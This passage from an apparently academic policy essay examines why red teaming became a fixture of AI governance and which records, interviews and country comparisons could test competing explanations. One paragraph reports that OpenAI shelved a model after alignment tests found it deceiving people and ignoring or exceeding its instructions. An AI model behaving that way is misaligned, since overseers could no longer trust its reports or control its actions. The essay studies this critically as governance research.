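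The case is less useful as evidence about red teaming. Jain referred to alignment tests, which examine how a model behaves when it pursues a task, including whether it deceives people or exceeds its instructions. In some of these tests, evaluators put the model under pressure as a red team would, and Britain's AI Security Institute has an "alignment red team". In others, evaluators only observe the model. The public statements do not distinguish between the two kinds of test, so nobody can credit the decision to red teaming alone.

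OpenAI also made the decision itself. Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral" and thinks that no private company should have this power, since rivals might choose differently. No public limit agreed with a government or non-profit required the decision, so it does little to support the cooperation argument. European law makes this less clear, because OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable. The Commission had been able to enforce the underlying duties since August. OpenAI does not mention the code in its published reasons, but it may have done so in its internal records.

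On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, as "Critical" for cybersecurity. By the company's definition, this means the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model. Deceptive and overreaching behaviour stopped a launch, but the danger that most concerned national-security officials did not. This fits security framing less well than the inheritance explanation, in which a company withdraws a product that does not work properly. The difference also has a practical reason, since filters and customer checks can keep a dangerous skill from many users but help less when the model itself ignores its instructions.

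The decision to shelve the model had a limited effect. OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks afterwards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists alignment tests under internal use, a separate stage from public release, so the company may still use a model internally that it never releases to customers. One shelved model shows that bad results can matter, but it doesn't rule out that they seldom do.

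### The missing records

Researchers have begun parts of this work. Spelda and Stritecky posed the question, Singh and colleagues interviewed testers, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compared finished texts. Studying how officials chose red teaming and wrote it into those texts requires different sources.

The most valuable evidence would be drafts of the July 2023 commitments and of Biden's order, which could show when red teaming entered the text and what it replaced. If an early draft proposed licences or compulsory audits, and red teaming replaced them after companies commented, that would strongly support the cooperation argument, although the cooperation would then look more like bargaining than joint problem-solving. If red teaming first appeared in a memo about weapons from national-security staff, that would be very strong evidence for security framing. If a first draft written before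 any meeting with companies already contained the 2020 definition, that would favour inheritance.

Drafts could also settle the narrower question of how bias came to be missing from the first reporting duty. They could show whether security officials deleted it late or the list never included it, which would mean quite different things.

Officials' comments on the drafts would test Spelda and Stritecky's claim that the government accepted alignment training and red teaming as sufficient. A comment that the tests proved a model safe would strongly support the claim, while a comment that the tests were poor but the best available would count heavily against it.

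The Presidential Records Act lets the public request Biden's records from January 2030, five years after he left office, though some confidential advice can stay closed for longer. People can already request records from agencies such as the Commerce Department. Even a refused request can help. Protect Democracy learned of a draft order from 24 May 2026 through the government's list of withheld records. Comparing that draft with the text Trump signed nine days later might show who asked for which changes.

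Lobbying and meeting records are easier to find but are weaker evidence. American lobbyists file quarterly reports that list the subjects they raised and the offices they contacted, but not what anyone said. The Biden White House also published visitor logs. Several company visits just before red teaming entered a draft would support the cooperation explanation, while several visits from defence and intelligence staff would support the security framing explanation. Either pattern would be weak evidence, since people meet for many reasons. An email from a company with the proposed definition attached would be much stronger evidence.

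Interviews with the drafters could fill gaps in the documents. Van Evera recommends interviewing participants in events because they often noticed things that nobody wrote down. The most useful question to ask the drafters would be which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. Answers about a shared need for a workable test would favour cooperation, while answers about enemies and weapons would favour security framing. If a drafter said that everyone in the field already used red teaming, that would support inheritance. Memory and pride will distort some answers, so an admission that embarrasses the speaker should be given more weight than a success story.

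The last kind of evidence is a comparison of countries. Van Evera describes the "method of difference", in which a researcher compares cases that are alike in most respects but differ in the one under study. Here, the countries would have similar AI industries and similar access to models, but their governments would have described AI differently. If red teaming became official just as quickly where ministers talked about consumer protection or culture as where they talked about national security, security framing could not be a necessary cause. If red teaming spread only where ministers talked about national security, that would support the security explanation more than any single document could.

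Singapore's government used red teaming in 2024 to look for cultural bias, which suggests that a government can adopt the method without treating AI as a security threat. But Singapore's decision was not clearly independent of American influence, because Washington had already made red teaming famous and Singapore worked with Humane Intelligence, whose founder had helped to run the DEF CON contest. Most other comparisons have the same problem, since the G7 code and the British paper for Bletchley both overlapped with the promises made in Washington. These countries were copying one another and dealing with the same few companies, so ten governments with similar rules may amount to only two or three independent cases.

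China might be a better test, since its regulators were outside the G7 and had their own concerns about speech. Researchers would need to find out whether Chinese companies were red-teaming their models before any regulator asked. If they were, and they looked for the same faults as American companies, that would support the inheritance explanation. If they began only after official instructions and mainly tested for forbidden topics, that would suggest that government fears mattered more than engineers' habits.
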